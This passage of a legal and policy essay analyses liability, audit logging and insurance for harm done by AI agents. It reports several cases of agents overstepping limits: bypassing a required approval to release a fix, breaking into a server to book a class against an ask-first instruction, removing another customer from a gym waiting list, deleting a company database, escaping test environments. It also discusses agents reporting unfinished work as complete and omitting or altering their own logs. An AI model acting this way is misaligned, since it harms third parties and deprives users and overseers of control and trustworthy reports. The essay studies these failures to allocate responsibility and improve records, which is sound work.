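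For Alice, the group proposed the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She could have watched the agent all night, but that would have defeated the purpose of delegating the booking. It's hard to see what else she should have done. Her safeguard was only text in a prompt, and one member described a real agent that had bypassed a firmer one. That agent had fixed a software bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. It found a workaround and released the fix without approval.

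**Foreseeability.** Only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, so one view in the group was that a company could be liable if its trading agent stole from other users' accounts. The company might not foresee theft, but it should foresee financial loss, if only from bad trades. A hack by a personal assistant is a harder case. The group thought a defendant could call it an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from everyday errands. That argument was stronger when the group published its paper in May 2026 than it is now.

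If the agent's written reasoning is accurate, it overrode Alice's instruction rather than overlooking it, so a firmer prompt would probably not have prevented the hack. But models' explanations do not always match what produced the action. The model's training, Y's design and Alice's wording could also have jointly caused the hack, and dividing the loss among the responsible parties would be slow and expensive even with good evidence.

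The group accepted that everyone in the story might have taken reasonable care. If so, Z and its customers would recover nothing in negligence.

The employee rule would produce a different problem. If a court treated the agent as Alice's employee, she would be liable for Z's downtime and the stolen identities, even though she did everything a careful customer could. The agent was not on a frolic, because it broke in to get her the class she wanted. The contractor test works better here, since it directs the claim towards the companies that built the agent. A court could also hold Y liable by treating the agent as Y's worker rather than Alice's.

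### The Australian waiting list

The Australian fitness-class incident, which became news three months later, was similar. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* gives a fuller account. The user, "Andrew", had OpenClaw book his morning classes, and the agent reportedly bypassed the gym's limits and booked months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The agent removed the person at the top of the list and told Andrew that it had "tested this" and that he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it said it couldn't.

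The agent had found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a place. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, linked the episode to specification gaming, in which a system achieves the stated objective by a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. It relied on ABC News's report from the day before rather than its own investigation. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted his story, so some caution is warranted.

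If the account is right, Andrew is in a weaker position than Alice. He raised the idea of jumping the queue, and none of the reports mentions an instruction to ask first. Still, he had asked a question, and the agent responded by doing it. Under Yao's sorting rule, the removal was joint planning because it moved him closer to a class, and the agent should have asked first because the act was irreversible and hurt someone else. The gym's software supplier shares some responsibility for the missing check. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading labs will usually refuse to do this sort of thing.

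The other customer lost one place on a waiting list, and nobody will sue over that. The incident matters more as evidence that a booking assistant can attack the booking system. A company that supplies one can no longer claim very convincingly that this was unforeseeable.

### Fault or strict liability

Strict liability is the obvious alternative when everyone has been careful, and the Singapore group considered how it might work. Claimants could sue any one of a defined set of companies, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer, and those companies would then divide the cost. Alternatively, the law could name one of these companies to pay first and recover from the others.

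Suppose Z loses S$50,000 and its customers lose S$40,000 in total. The table compares negligence with full strict liability and with strict liability under two of the limits the group discussed. The S$60,000 cap is invented, and the victims share it in proportion to their losses.

| Rule | Z recovers | Customers recover | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, where everyone was careful | S$0 | S$0 | S$90,000 |
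| Strict liability without a limit | S$50,000 | S$40,000 | S$0 |
| Strict liability one step from the agent's act | S$50,000 | S$0 | S$40,000 |
| Strict liability capped at S$60,000 | S$33,333 | S$26,667 | S$30,000 |

Supporters argued that victims should not have to trace a fault through training, system design and deployment, and that clear rules would make people more willing to use agents. Companies that had to pay would also have a reason to limit what their agents can do.

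Opponents had two main concerns. The first was moral hazard, since users who bear no loss may be careless. The second was that a company that invested in testing would be liable on the same terms as one that did not. This second concern is weaker than it sounds, because a careful company is still liable for incidents but has fewer of them. Suppose Y faces a 60 percent chance each year of a S$90,000 incident, and safeguards costing S$20,000 would cut that to 30 percent. Under strict liability, the safeguards reduce Y's average losses by S$27,000 a year, so Y gains S$7,000 by buying them.

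The other concern, open-ended liability, has more force. The same break-in could have exposed ten files or ten million. Legislators have usually reserved strict liability for dangerous activities or for products with a limited purpose, and a general-purpose agent does not clearly fit either category. Some members thought *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) was a useful precedent. In that case, water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay without proof of carelessness. Others objected to classing agents with "dangerous things". The one-step limit reduces this liability, but in Z's case it excludes the people whose identities were stolen, who were the least able to protect themselves.

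One compromise is to keep fault as the test but make it easier to prove. The group discussed presumptions that would shift the burden of proof, and courts can already infer fault from what happened. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that a court could reasonably infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining its data. An agent breaking into a server is arguably as clear a sign that something went wrong, though it doesn't show which company was at fault. Lior would often hold the frontier labs mainly responsible, with a share for companies whose hosting or deployment choices contributed. Ryan Calo doubts that US courts will adopt strict liability, but he thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security.

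### A frolic with nobody to sue

If Morison's driver had been on a frolic, the pedestrian could still have sued the driver. When a court calls an AI agent's act a frolic, the deployer is not liable and there is no one else to sue, so the firm next door would have to bear its £3,000 loss itself.

Yao would move the loss to the developer through strict product liability, on the theory that a system that can abandon its user's goal without checking is defectively designed. This is fair to the deployer, but many victims have no such claim. If Calo is right, American courts are unlikely to allow it. Singapore's product liability laws don't cover losses from AI, and the new EU directive doesn't cover businesses or purely financial losses. In such places, the frolic rule would take away the firm's claim against the hotel, and the firm would get nothing in return unless it could prove that somebody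 had been negligent.

It is also unclear how a court would apply the rule, because section 7.07 depends partly on what the employee intended. An agent doesn't have a driver's personal reasons for a detour, such as visiting a friend, and its written reasoning is uncertain evidence of why it acted. A court could instead look for a connection between the instruction and the act, as Yao proposes, but a lawyer can usually find one if the instruction is broad enough. For example, if the manager had also told the agent to keep costs down, the hotel's opponents would argue that it was following that instruction by mining to pay the water bill.

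As suggested for acts between tasks, the deployer should be liable to the victim, and whether the act was a frolic should matter only when the deployer and the provider divide the cost. The hotel would pay the launderette and the firm next door. It would then have a strong case for recovering the £3,000 from the provider, because no instruction led to the mining. The £900 is more debatable, since the hotel gave the agent control of the valves, and the two companies should settle by contract who bears it.

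This solution suits businesses, which can buy insurance and negotiate with their suppliers. It would be harsh on Alice, who can't practically do either. When the user is a consumer, the company that supplied the agent should pay first.

### AB 316 and the federal position

Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* whether a developer, deployer or user can avoid responsibility by saying that the machine acted by itself. California's AB 316 has ruled out that defence since 1 January 2026.

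The law removes one defense but does not create a new claim. If Z sued in California, it would still have to prove negligence or a product defect. Y could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to break in, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, that something else caused the loss, or that Z's security was poor. Because an agent's autonomy often makes its acts hard to foresee, Y may be able to reuse some of the barred argument when disputing foreseeability.

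Courts will also have to decide how AB 316 affects frolic and detour. A deployer that says its agent was on a frolic comes close to saying that the agent acted autonomously. The deployer would reply that it isn't raising a defence, because a claimant who relies on vicarious liability has to show that the act was within the scope of the job. The law's purpose favours the claimant, but the deployer's reply has merit.

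Federal officials have also endorsed liability, though in less detail. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in mid-October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks wanted developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products, and argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm".

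Taken literally, that demand is stricter than negligence, because it makes no exception for a company that took care. But the task force did not say what would happen to a company that ignored it, and legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to enforce the demand. Few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was also unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

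## Keeping records that show when a task began and ended

A task boundary can settle a dispute only if someone can later show when the task began and ended. In ride-hailing, the company's app records those times, but the driver's personal insurer also needs them because it can refuse a claim if the driver was logged on. The insurer usually has to ask the company whether that was the case.

California's *Public Utilities Code section 5435* (2015) therefore requires a ride-hailing company or its insurer to cooperate with other insurers investigating a claim, including by providing "the precise times" that the driver logged on and off. It sets no deadline for providing these times and does not specify what period around the accident they must cover. It also gives no rights to the injured person, who has to get the times from an insurer or through a lawsuit.

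Florida's statute, *Transportation network companies* (2024), is more specific. If anyone directly involved in an accident or the driver's insurer asks, the company must immediately provide the driver's log-on and log-off times for the 12 hours before and after the accident. The later records would show whether a driver had logged on after crashing to get better cover, an abuse the companies had warned about in California. NCOIL, a national body of state legislators, uses the same window in its *Model Act to Regulate Insurance Requirements for Transportation Network Companies* (2015).

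Florida also requires an independent accountant, paid by the company, to report every two years on whether the company has followed these rules. A bad report costs the company $10,000, and a second one the next year costs $20,000.

Florida's duty does not cover the time when the driver accepted a ride, although more money often depends on it than on the log-on time. For a pedestrian with $600,000 of injuries, the company's required cover pays nothing if the driver had not logged on, $50,000 if he had logged on but not accepted a ride, and $600,000 if he had accepted one. The driver must disclose on request whether he was on a ride, but he has an interest in the answer. California's wording is broader, because log-on times are only one example of the information that the companies must exchange.

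A 12-hour window suits cars because a crash usually follows the driving error within seconds. It would have been too short for the hotel. Water reached the flat around midnight on Friday, so the window would have started at noon that day. It would have included the valve opening at 21:00 but not the timer the agent set on Thursday. For an agent, the duty should cover every record with the task's identifier, however old, plus records of the agent's other actions within a fixed window.

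### Why one party's log is not enough

Suppose the dental clinic's provider claims that nothing from Monday's job was still running after 10:00, and its log has no later entries. Someone who reads only that log can't tell whether the script stopped or kept sending texts without recording them.

Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. If an agent could have broken a rule without changing any record outside its operator's control, no reliable test of those records can confirm that it followed the rule. Disproving such a claim is easier. A single 10:30 entry in the texting company's log would show that the provider was wrong, if the entry could be tied to the script.

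This is the main reason the clinic should be able to read the provider's log. The clinic can compare the entries with records from its own server and the texting company, and notice what is missing. If only the provider can read the log, it can also choose which entries to produce. In *Kim*, the injured pedestrian had to rely on Uber's data about when the driver went offline.

The proof assumes that the second record is accurate and that the operator can't change it. Zhao counts a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm as independent. That may be good enough for an internal audit, but an outsider suing the firm has less reason to trust it. In the clinic example, the texting company's record would be better evidence because the company gains little from either side winning.

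Sharing the clinic's logs could expose patients' details. NIST also warns that organisations often leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs, and someone could use these to get into the calendar. The parties can reduce these risks by sharing only times, identifiers and the changes in dispute, and letting an independent examiner read the rest.

### The fields of the record

The clinic's record would need six kinds of entry.

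| Field | Entry for Monday's job | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Practice manager, 09:00, with the full text | The clinic's login system |
| Task identifier | One code on every calendar change, script and text order | The provider's software creates it, and every other system repeats it |
| Credentials | Calendar keys issued a week earlier and revoked at 17:00 | The clinic's access server |
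| Outside changes | 900 appointments; the recipient, wording and time of each text | The calendar and the texting company |
| Processes still running | One script at 10:00, which stopped at 10:40 | The clinic's server |
| Completion claim and check | "Complete" at 10:00; calendars matched at 10:05; texts unchecked | The provider's software writes the claim, and the clinic writes the check |

The entry for running processes might have prevented the loss. If the manager had seen at 10:00 that a script was still sending texts, she could have stopped it before the first wrong text went out at 10:30. The last field records both the agent's claim and a check of the actual state because agents often report unfinished work as finished.

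The start and end of a task need their own log entries. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out that a log with a phase missing may not show whether the phase never happened or nobody recorded it. They suggest that explicit markers for entering and leaving each phase may be necessary. Without them, the parties would have to infer the end of the task from whatever the agent logged last.

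Each entry also needs enough detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. At the clinic, an entry containing only "text sent" wouldn't identify the 60 patients who got the wrong time.

Records of approvals need particular care. In Zhao's invented case, a firm's agent emails an attachment to a press address, and the agent's own chat window records that a user confirmed it. The firm's policy requires a permission from a separate server, naming the recipient and the exact file, and that server has no such permission. The email therefore broke the policy, despite the confirmation. The clinic could likewise have its own server record the manager's 09:20 approval and the plan she approved. Even that record would show only that someone using her account clicked to approve. NIST warns that people who get too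 many requests start to click "allow" by reflex.

Software can keep such records with little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per action for a system that checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record. For a job with 1,800 actions, that would add about 15 seconds. Storing the records and protecting the privacy of the patients in them would probably be a greater burden.

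### What tracing and identity standards supply

Developers already use tracing to find faults in software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out common names for what an AI agent's trace should contain. A span is the record of one operation, such as a call to an agent. The conventions are still in development and require only two fields on every agent call, the names of the operation and the model's provider.

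The conventions require an agent's identifier only where it applies, and a conversation identifier only where one is available. A conversation is a session, which can contain many tasks. Message text, including the user's instruction, isn't recorded by default because it is likely to contain sensitive information. The conventions recommend recording why the model stopped generating text, but a value of "stop" doesn't mean the job is finished. The clinic's agent could have produced that value at 10:00 while its script was still running.

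OpenTelemetry has since added a span for a whole workflow, which may correspond more closely to a task. Tracing tools can also sample, keeping only some traces. That is sensible for finding common faults, but a discarded trace could matter in a lawsuit.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a fuller record for work that one agent hands to another. The record identifies the workflow, the task, the call that started it, and both agents. It also includes the caller's permissions and the outcome, but has no field for the person who gave the original instruction.

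The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on that link. One of its working groups adopted a draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and then replaced it. A related proposal, *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), lists the original draft's minimum audit fields, including the agent's identity, whom it acts for, the action it requested and whether it got permission. The proposal also notes that the draft defined no signed record of that permission. According to Zhao, the replacement requires tamper-evident records, but its minimum fields still omit details such as an email's recipient. Another proposal, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), would combine records from agents, identity systems and outside services into one trail.

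NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it asked how agents could log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation. It listed existing standards that might help. OAuth manages permissions, SPIFFE gives software an identity that other systems can verify, and SCIM can create, update and revoke identities across systems.

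The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre has released a summary of them, but it is still collecting comments and hasn't yet published a project description (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) The project will start with agents inside organisations, so it won't immediately help someone harmed by a stranger's agent.

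| Field | Partly supplied by | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | IETF draft; OpenTelemetry, if the developer turns on message text | Proof of who typed it, if the agent shares that person's account |
| Task identifier | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | A rule that every company's systems must pass it on |
| Credentials | OAuth and SCIM | A link between each key and the task that needed it |
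| Outside changes | OpenTelemetry's tool calls; IETF draft | Confirmation from the system that changed |
| Processes still running | None of these | The whole field |
| Completion claim and check | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for the claim | The check |

A contract that refers only to "industry-standard logging" would therefore leave out the entries for the running processes and the check, which would have shown the clinic's task was unfinished.

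Legislation doesn't fill these gaps yet. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, but Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The duty starts in December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another, and many ordinary agents won't count as high-risk. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) predicts that the first cross-industry requirement for agent audit trails will probably come only after an incident forces it.

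### How records fail

Logs from different systems can put events in the wrong order if their clocks don't match. In Zhao's case, the permission server records an approval at 10:02:11, the agent records sending the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway records delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock was five seconds slow, the approval came at 10:02:16, after the email had gone. Signs of a clock mismatch often include an impossible order, such as a reply logged before its request, or a gap between two logs that stays the same all day. Identifiers can help establish the true order. The agent's entry names the permission it used, so the permission must already have existed, whatever the clocks show.

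Time zones cause larger errors. In summer, a British server set to Universal Time would record the clinic's first wrong text at 09:30 rather than 10:30. Someone who missed the difference would think the text was sent half an hour before the agent's completion message instead of half an hour after.

**A sub-agent lacks its parent's identifier.** Nian and colleagues describe one agent that delegates a task to another, which uses an outside tool and gets sensitive data back. The log shows the second agent's call but not who started the task. Such a gap shows up as an action in an outside system that matches no known task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping these trails coherent. If two companies' agents deal with each other directly, the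 contract has to name who is responsible. As a possible technical fix, NIST describes tokens that carry the original authorisation along the whole chain of calls.

When an agent works under a person's own account, the records also fail to show which of them acted. In another part of Zhao's case, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account.

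**The agent can edit its log.** Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection, from weakest to strongest: none, a log that accepts only additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain to hide a change, unless another party holds a copy of an earlier code.

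None of this reveals an event that the agent never logged. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The test was small, but its results for omissions are what Zhao's proof predicts. A supplier that calls its log "tamper-proof" may mean only that nobody has changed the entries the agent recorded.

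**Records can be gone before a claim arrives.** Zhao's firm loses an hour of its server's log when it moves its storage. At the clinic, patients might complain within a day, but a leaked medical record could go unnoticed for years. The ride-hailing duties don't specify how long a company must keep its log-on times, and the Model Context Protocol lets a client delete its task records as soon as it asks to cancel the task.

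Records should be kept for at least as long as someone can bring a claim. That could mean ten years or more for a product in the EU, which is a long time to keep patients' messages. The clinic could keep times, identifiers and codes calculated from the messages for the full period and delete the messages earlier. If someone later produced a copy of a message, comparing its code with the stored one would show whether the copy was genuine.

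### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, which looks like the best evidence because a court could read why the agent did something. In the Singapore group's hypothetical case, the agent that broke into the cloud company wrote that it would have consulted Alice, but she was asleep.

The text is good evidence that the agent had received her instruction to ask first, since the agent mentioned the instruction there. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to record reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. A rejected plan to wait until morning would show that the agent had considered a safer option.

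But the text doesn't prove that the agent broke in because Alice was asleep. A model produces its reasoning the same way it produces other output, by generating likely text, so the reasoning may not describe the calculation that led to the action. An investigator could test the explanation by running the same agent again with Alice awake. If it still broke in without asking, it probably didn't do so the first time because she was asleep. The test would require the same model version, settings and stored memory, and it would take many runs because an agent can act differently each time.

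An explanation written after the event is even weaker evidence. A model asked to explain its actions can write a plausible account from the record of what happened, as an outsider could. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database later wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, but this confession adds little to Railway's record of the deletion command.

Yao would rely mainly on the log of instructions, tool calls and results to establish when a task began and ended, arguing that research into how neural networks work isn't yet reliable enough for a court to depend on. Relying on the log is sensible because both sides can check it against other records.

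### Who should bear the doubt

Suppose the provider's log for Monday is missing, and nobody can tell whether the wrong texts came from the agent's script or from a receptionist using the same account. The person making a claim ordinarily has to prove it, so the clinic would lose and have to bear the £4,000 itself.

That gives the provider a reason to lose its logs. Suppose it faces ten such disputes of £4,000 each, with no evidence other than its logs, and complete logs would show it was responsible in six.

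| Who bears the doubt | Provider pays if it keeps its logs | Provider pays if it loses them |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant | £24,000 | £0 |
| Both, equally | £24,000 | £20,000 |
| The provider | £24,000 | £40,000 |

In this example, the provider still saves £4,000 by losing its logs if the loss is split, even though a split looks fair. It has a financial reason to keep them only if it bears all or most of the loss in cases of doubt. It can also keep its own log more cheaply than anyone else can. The EU's product liability rules already take a similar approach, since a court presumes a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered.

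The objection to this is that innocent people lose records too. In the example, the provider would pay £16,000 for four losses it didn't cause. Customers who learned that a log was gone might bring claims they would otherwise have dropped, and providers might respond by keeping every patient's message forever. Zhao argues that an auditor shouldn't report a violation just because damaged records don't show a permission, since the permission may have existed.

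Zhao is right about what an auditor should report but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty. A court can decide who pays even when it doesn't know what happened. US federal courts are cautious about punishing parties for losing electronic records. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can have a jury presume that lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The rule also applies only to records that the party should have preserved because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one, so routine deletion before then usually has no penalty.

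A contract can go further by setting a presumption against a party that is missing a record it had agreed to keep. The presumption should apply only for as long as the party had agreed to keep the record, and only to the point that the record would have settled. Other evidence could still rebut it. For example, if the provider lost the log of what its script sent, the texting company's records might show that the texts came from a receptionist's computer. If the clinic lost its own server's log, the presumption would be against the clinic. If neither had agreed to keep the record, the claimant would have to prove the point as usual.

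Insurers may also push for better records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. A deployer without records might then struggle to collect on its policy, even if the provider was responsible for keeping them.

The flat's owner never agreed to keep records and couldn't have recorded what the hotel's agent did, but she can show that the water came from the pool above her. If the hotel and its provider can't show whether the valve opened during a task, that should affect only how they divide the £12,000.

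## Writing the boundaries into contracts and insurance

A provider that promises to reimburse the hotel for floods will usually want insurance to cover that promise, and the hotel will want its own insurance for losses the promise doesn't cover. The contract and both policies should use the same start and end events for the agent's task. But many insurers are still deciding whether they cover AI agents at all, so a drafter has to check first that coverage is available.

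### Policies that don't mention AI

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk by name. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. The figure comes from Trout and colleagues. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures agents and so gains if businesses think their existing policies are inadequate.

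A general liability policy that doesn't mention AI can help the policyholder. Under such a policy, the hotel's insurer would have trouble treating the flood differently from one that a careless porter caused. But the insurer never priced the risk of an agent opening valves at night, and Trout and colleagues describe such cover as "a legal battle between insurer and insured waiting to happen".

American insurers have started adding AI exclusions to policies that previously didn't mention AI. Many of them use standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which the forms define as a machine-based system or model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the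 insurance agents' trade association Big I, describes all three.

If the hotel were in the United States, the choice of form would matter a great deal:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. The hotel would have no cover for the flood or for the false accusations about the caterer.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. The hotel would still have cover for the flood.
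- CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work, and removes bodily injury and property damage. It would affect a provider that had bought such a policy to cover damage after its work was finished.

None of these exclusions depends on whether the agent was working on a task. The hotel could argue that Friday's flood came from an ordinary timer and that no AI was running when the valve opened. The insurer would reply that the model had set the timer to repeat. The insurer's argument looks stronger, because the flood would not have happened without the model's mistake.

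Trout and colleagues point out that the ISO definition covers both a chatbot that waits for the next question and an agent that acts for hours. Some insurers' own exclusions are broader. One from Berkley applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", which could include a supplier's AI that the policyholder didn't know about. The law firm Haynes Boone (2026) quotes another that excludes coverage for claims "in any way involving" AI, and reminds policyholders that they can negotiate such wording.

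It is harder to say how many policies now contain these exclusions. In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. Regulators have approved over 80 percent of the AI exclusions insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues. But insurers don't have to attach an approved form to every policy.

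In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, argues that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Claims Journal reported in August that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their existing wording rather than adding exclusions. Both accounts can be right because the ISO forms apply to general liability and not to cyber insurance, so a business could keep its cover for a data breach but lose it for a flood.

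### A loss with no attacker

The August report followed the attacks by agents that had left their test environments. It named MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers reviewing their cyber policies. Ryan Kratz, MSIG's head of cyber in North America, said insurers would have to keep reviewing their wording as AI became able to carry out attacks by itself. QBE said its cyber policies would still pay when AI led to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley said its customers wanted broad cyber policies to include AI risks, and that it was developing new cover.

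Those statements don't settle the hardest case. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to find and repair security holes. The agent exploits one of the holes, moves into other systems and exposes customers' data. The company has suffered a loss, but there was no hacker, and the agent had permission to be on the network when it started.

A cyber policy's definitions then determine whether it pays. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) advises policyholders to check whether their cover requires an outside attacker, malicious intent or unauthorised credentials. The exposed data may be enough to trigger a policy that covers any privacy breach. If the agent had instead made an expensive decision within its authority, some insurers might not treat the loss as a cyber event.

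Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses "the PocketOS problem" for the question of whether access with a valid key can be unauthorised. Cursor's agent deleted the database with a valid key that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. The deletion doesn't count as "unauthorised access" if the term means access without a working key, but PocketOS has a good argument if it means access the company hadn't agreed to. A drafter should ask for the second definition, because an agent often has keys to more than it should use.

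Some insurers have changed the definitions in their policies. Gangcuangco's *Coalition boosts cyber policies with affirmative AI endorsement* describes an addition to Coalition's cyber policies that counts incidents triggered by AI as security failures or data breaches. This helps when the result looks like a breach, but it probably wouldn't help in an example from Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, where an insurance adjuster's agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. Li puts that loss under errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers mistakes in professional or technical services.

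### Policies that name AI agents

From 1 January 2027 an American insurer, Cowbell, will sell smaller businesses a policy for harm that their AI agents cause. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval or producing an inaccurate or unsafe output. The policy may also cover money lost through unapproved actions and the bill when an agent gets stuck in a loop.

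Several of these events depend on what the agent was authorized to do rather than when it acted. This suits a persistent agent, since an unapproved payment counts whether or not the agent was working on a task at the time. But a deployer that never wrote down what its agent could do may struggle to show that the agent exceeded its authority. The owner in Shambaugh's case, who had allowed the agent to write a blog, would have had this difficulty.

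Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million of cover per organisation and lists "AI Agent Failures" as a category, including wrong decisions and improper use of tools. In February it joined the insurer Chaucer in selling two coordinated policies. Chaucer's policy covers cyber incidents and failures of technology services, while Armilla AI's covers an agent's behaviour where no cyber event has occurred. When a loss falls partly under each policy, rules fixed in advance divide it between them.

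None of these sellers' public descriptions specifies an event that starts or ends a task. The full policies may, but Zhu notes that insurers seldom publish them. A buyer who hasn't read the policy can't assume that "agent failure" covers a script still running after the agent has reported success.

The cover may also be too small. AI cover is often added to another policy and has a lower limit than the rest of that policy, so a company with $5 million of cyber insurance might have only $500,000 for a loss involving AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Standalone policies go up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much.

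### Which year's policy pays

An insurance policy has its own time limits, which apply in addition to any task boundary. General liability policies are usually occurrence policies, which pay if the injury or damage happened while the policy was in force, even if the claim is made years later. Liability cover in cyber policies is often claims-made, which means it pays if someone makes the claim while the policy is in force.

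A claims-made policy can also have a retroactive date, which excludes claims about anything the policyholder did before that date. An extended reporting period gives the policyholder more time after the policy ends to report claims about earlier acts. A cyber policy from Tokio Marine HCC, for example, covers a claim only if it is "first made" during the policy or the extended period and arises from an act on or after the retroactive date.

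Suppose the hotel tells its agent to cut the energy bill. On 20 November 2027 the agent switches off a heating cable that keeps an outdoor pipe from freezing. The pipe bursts on 3 February 2028 and floods a storeroom next door. The wine merchant who rents the storeroom doesn't open it until 12 March 2029, when he finds £30,000 of ruined stock. He makes a claim on 9 April. The hotel buys its insurance by the calendar year.

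If the hotel has occurrence policies, the 2028 policy pays, because the water did the damage that year. If it has claims-made policies, the 2029 policy pays, as long as its retroactive date is early enough.

Suppose the hotel changed claims-made insurers at the start of 2029, and the new policy has a retroactive date of 1 January 2028. The agent switched off the cable six weeks before that date. Under wording like Tokio Marine HCC's, the new insurer owes nothing. The old insurer owes nothing either, because its last policy had ended before the merchant claimed. The hotel therefore has no cover for this loss, even though it bought insurance every year. It could have avoided the problem with an earlier retroactive date, or with an extended reporting period of four months on the old policy.

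Slightly different wording could change the result. In a sample cyber policy from Chubb (2019), coverage depends on when the "incident" first occurred rather than when the policyholder acted. If the new insurer had used that test for this kind of loss, the hotel could argue that the incident was the burst pipe, which came after the retroactive date.

Some cyber policies use the date of discovery to determine which policy covers a policyholder's own losses. AmTrust has such a form, and PropertyCasualty360 (2021) explains that ISO chose discovery for its cyber form because months or years can pass before anyone notices an incident. If the wine had belonged to the hotel and a policy like this covered it, the 2029 policy would pay.

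The retroactive date should be no later than the day the agent first got access, so that harm from its old timers and keys stays covered. If the policy covers only acts during a task, the hotel also has to show that the energy task was open on 20 November.

Insurers also have to decide how many losses there were. Suppose the dental clinic's policy covers lost income, with the clinic bearing the first £1,000 of each loss. The 60 wrong texts cost £4,000, or about £67 each. The insurer pays £3,000 if they count as one loss, but nothing if they count as 60, because each loss is then under £1,000.

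Billions of dollars depended on whether such clauses treated the attacks on the Twin Towers as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify when several errors count as a single loss. The task identifier would work well for this, since every text from Monday's job carries the same code. The drawback is that if one task leaked 900 patients' records, all 900 claims would share a single limit.

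### A drafting procedure

The parties can draft the contract and check the insurance together:

1. List every state the agent can be in, including those in which nobody thinks it is working.
2. For each state, name one party to bear the loss and one policy to stand behind that party.
3. Read every exclusion in those policies and find a policy that covers what it removes.
4. Add a fallback for acts that fit no state, or whose state nobody can prove.
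5. Require one insurer or company to pay the victim before the others argue over shares.

For the hotel, the first two steps might produce this table.

| State of the agent | Who bears the loss in the end | Policy to check |
|---|---|---|
| The provider is installing or updating it | Provider | Provider's E&O policy |
| It is working on an instruction or standing order | Provider | Provider's E&O policy |
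| It is waiting for a manager's approval | Provider, as the task is still open | Provider's E&O policy |
| It has reported completion but left something running | Provider, until the later-of end | Provider's E&O policy |
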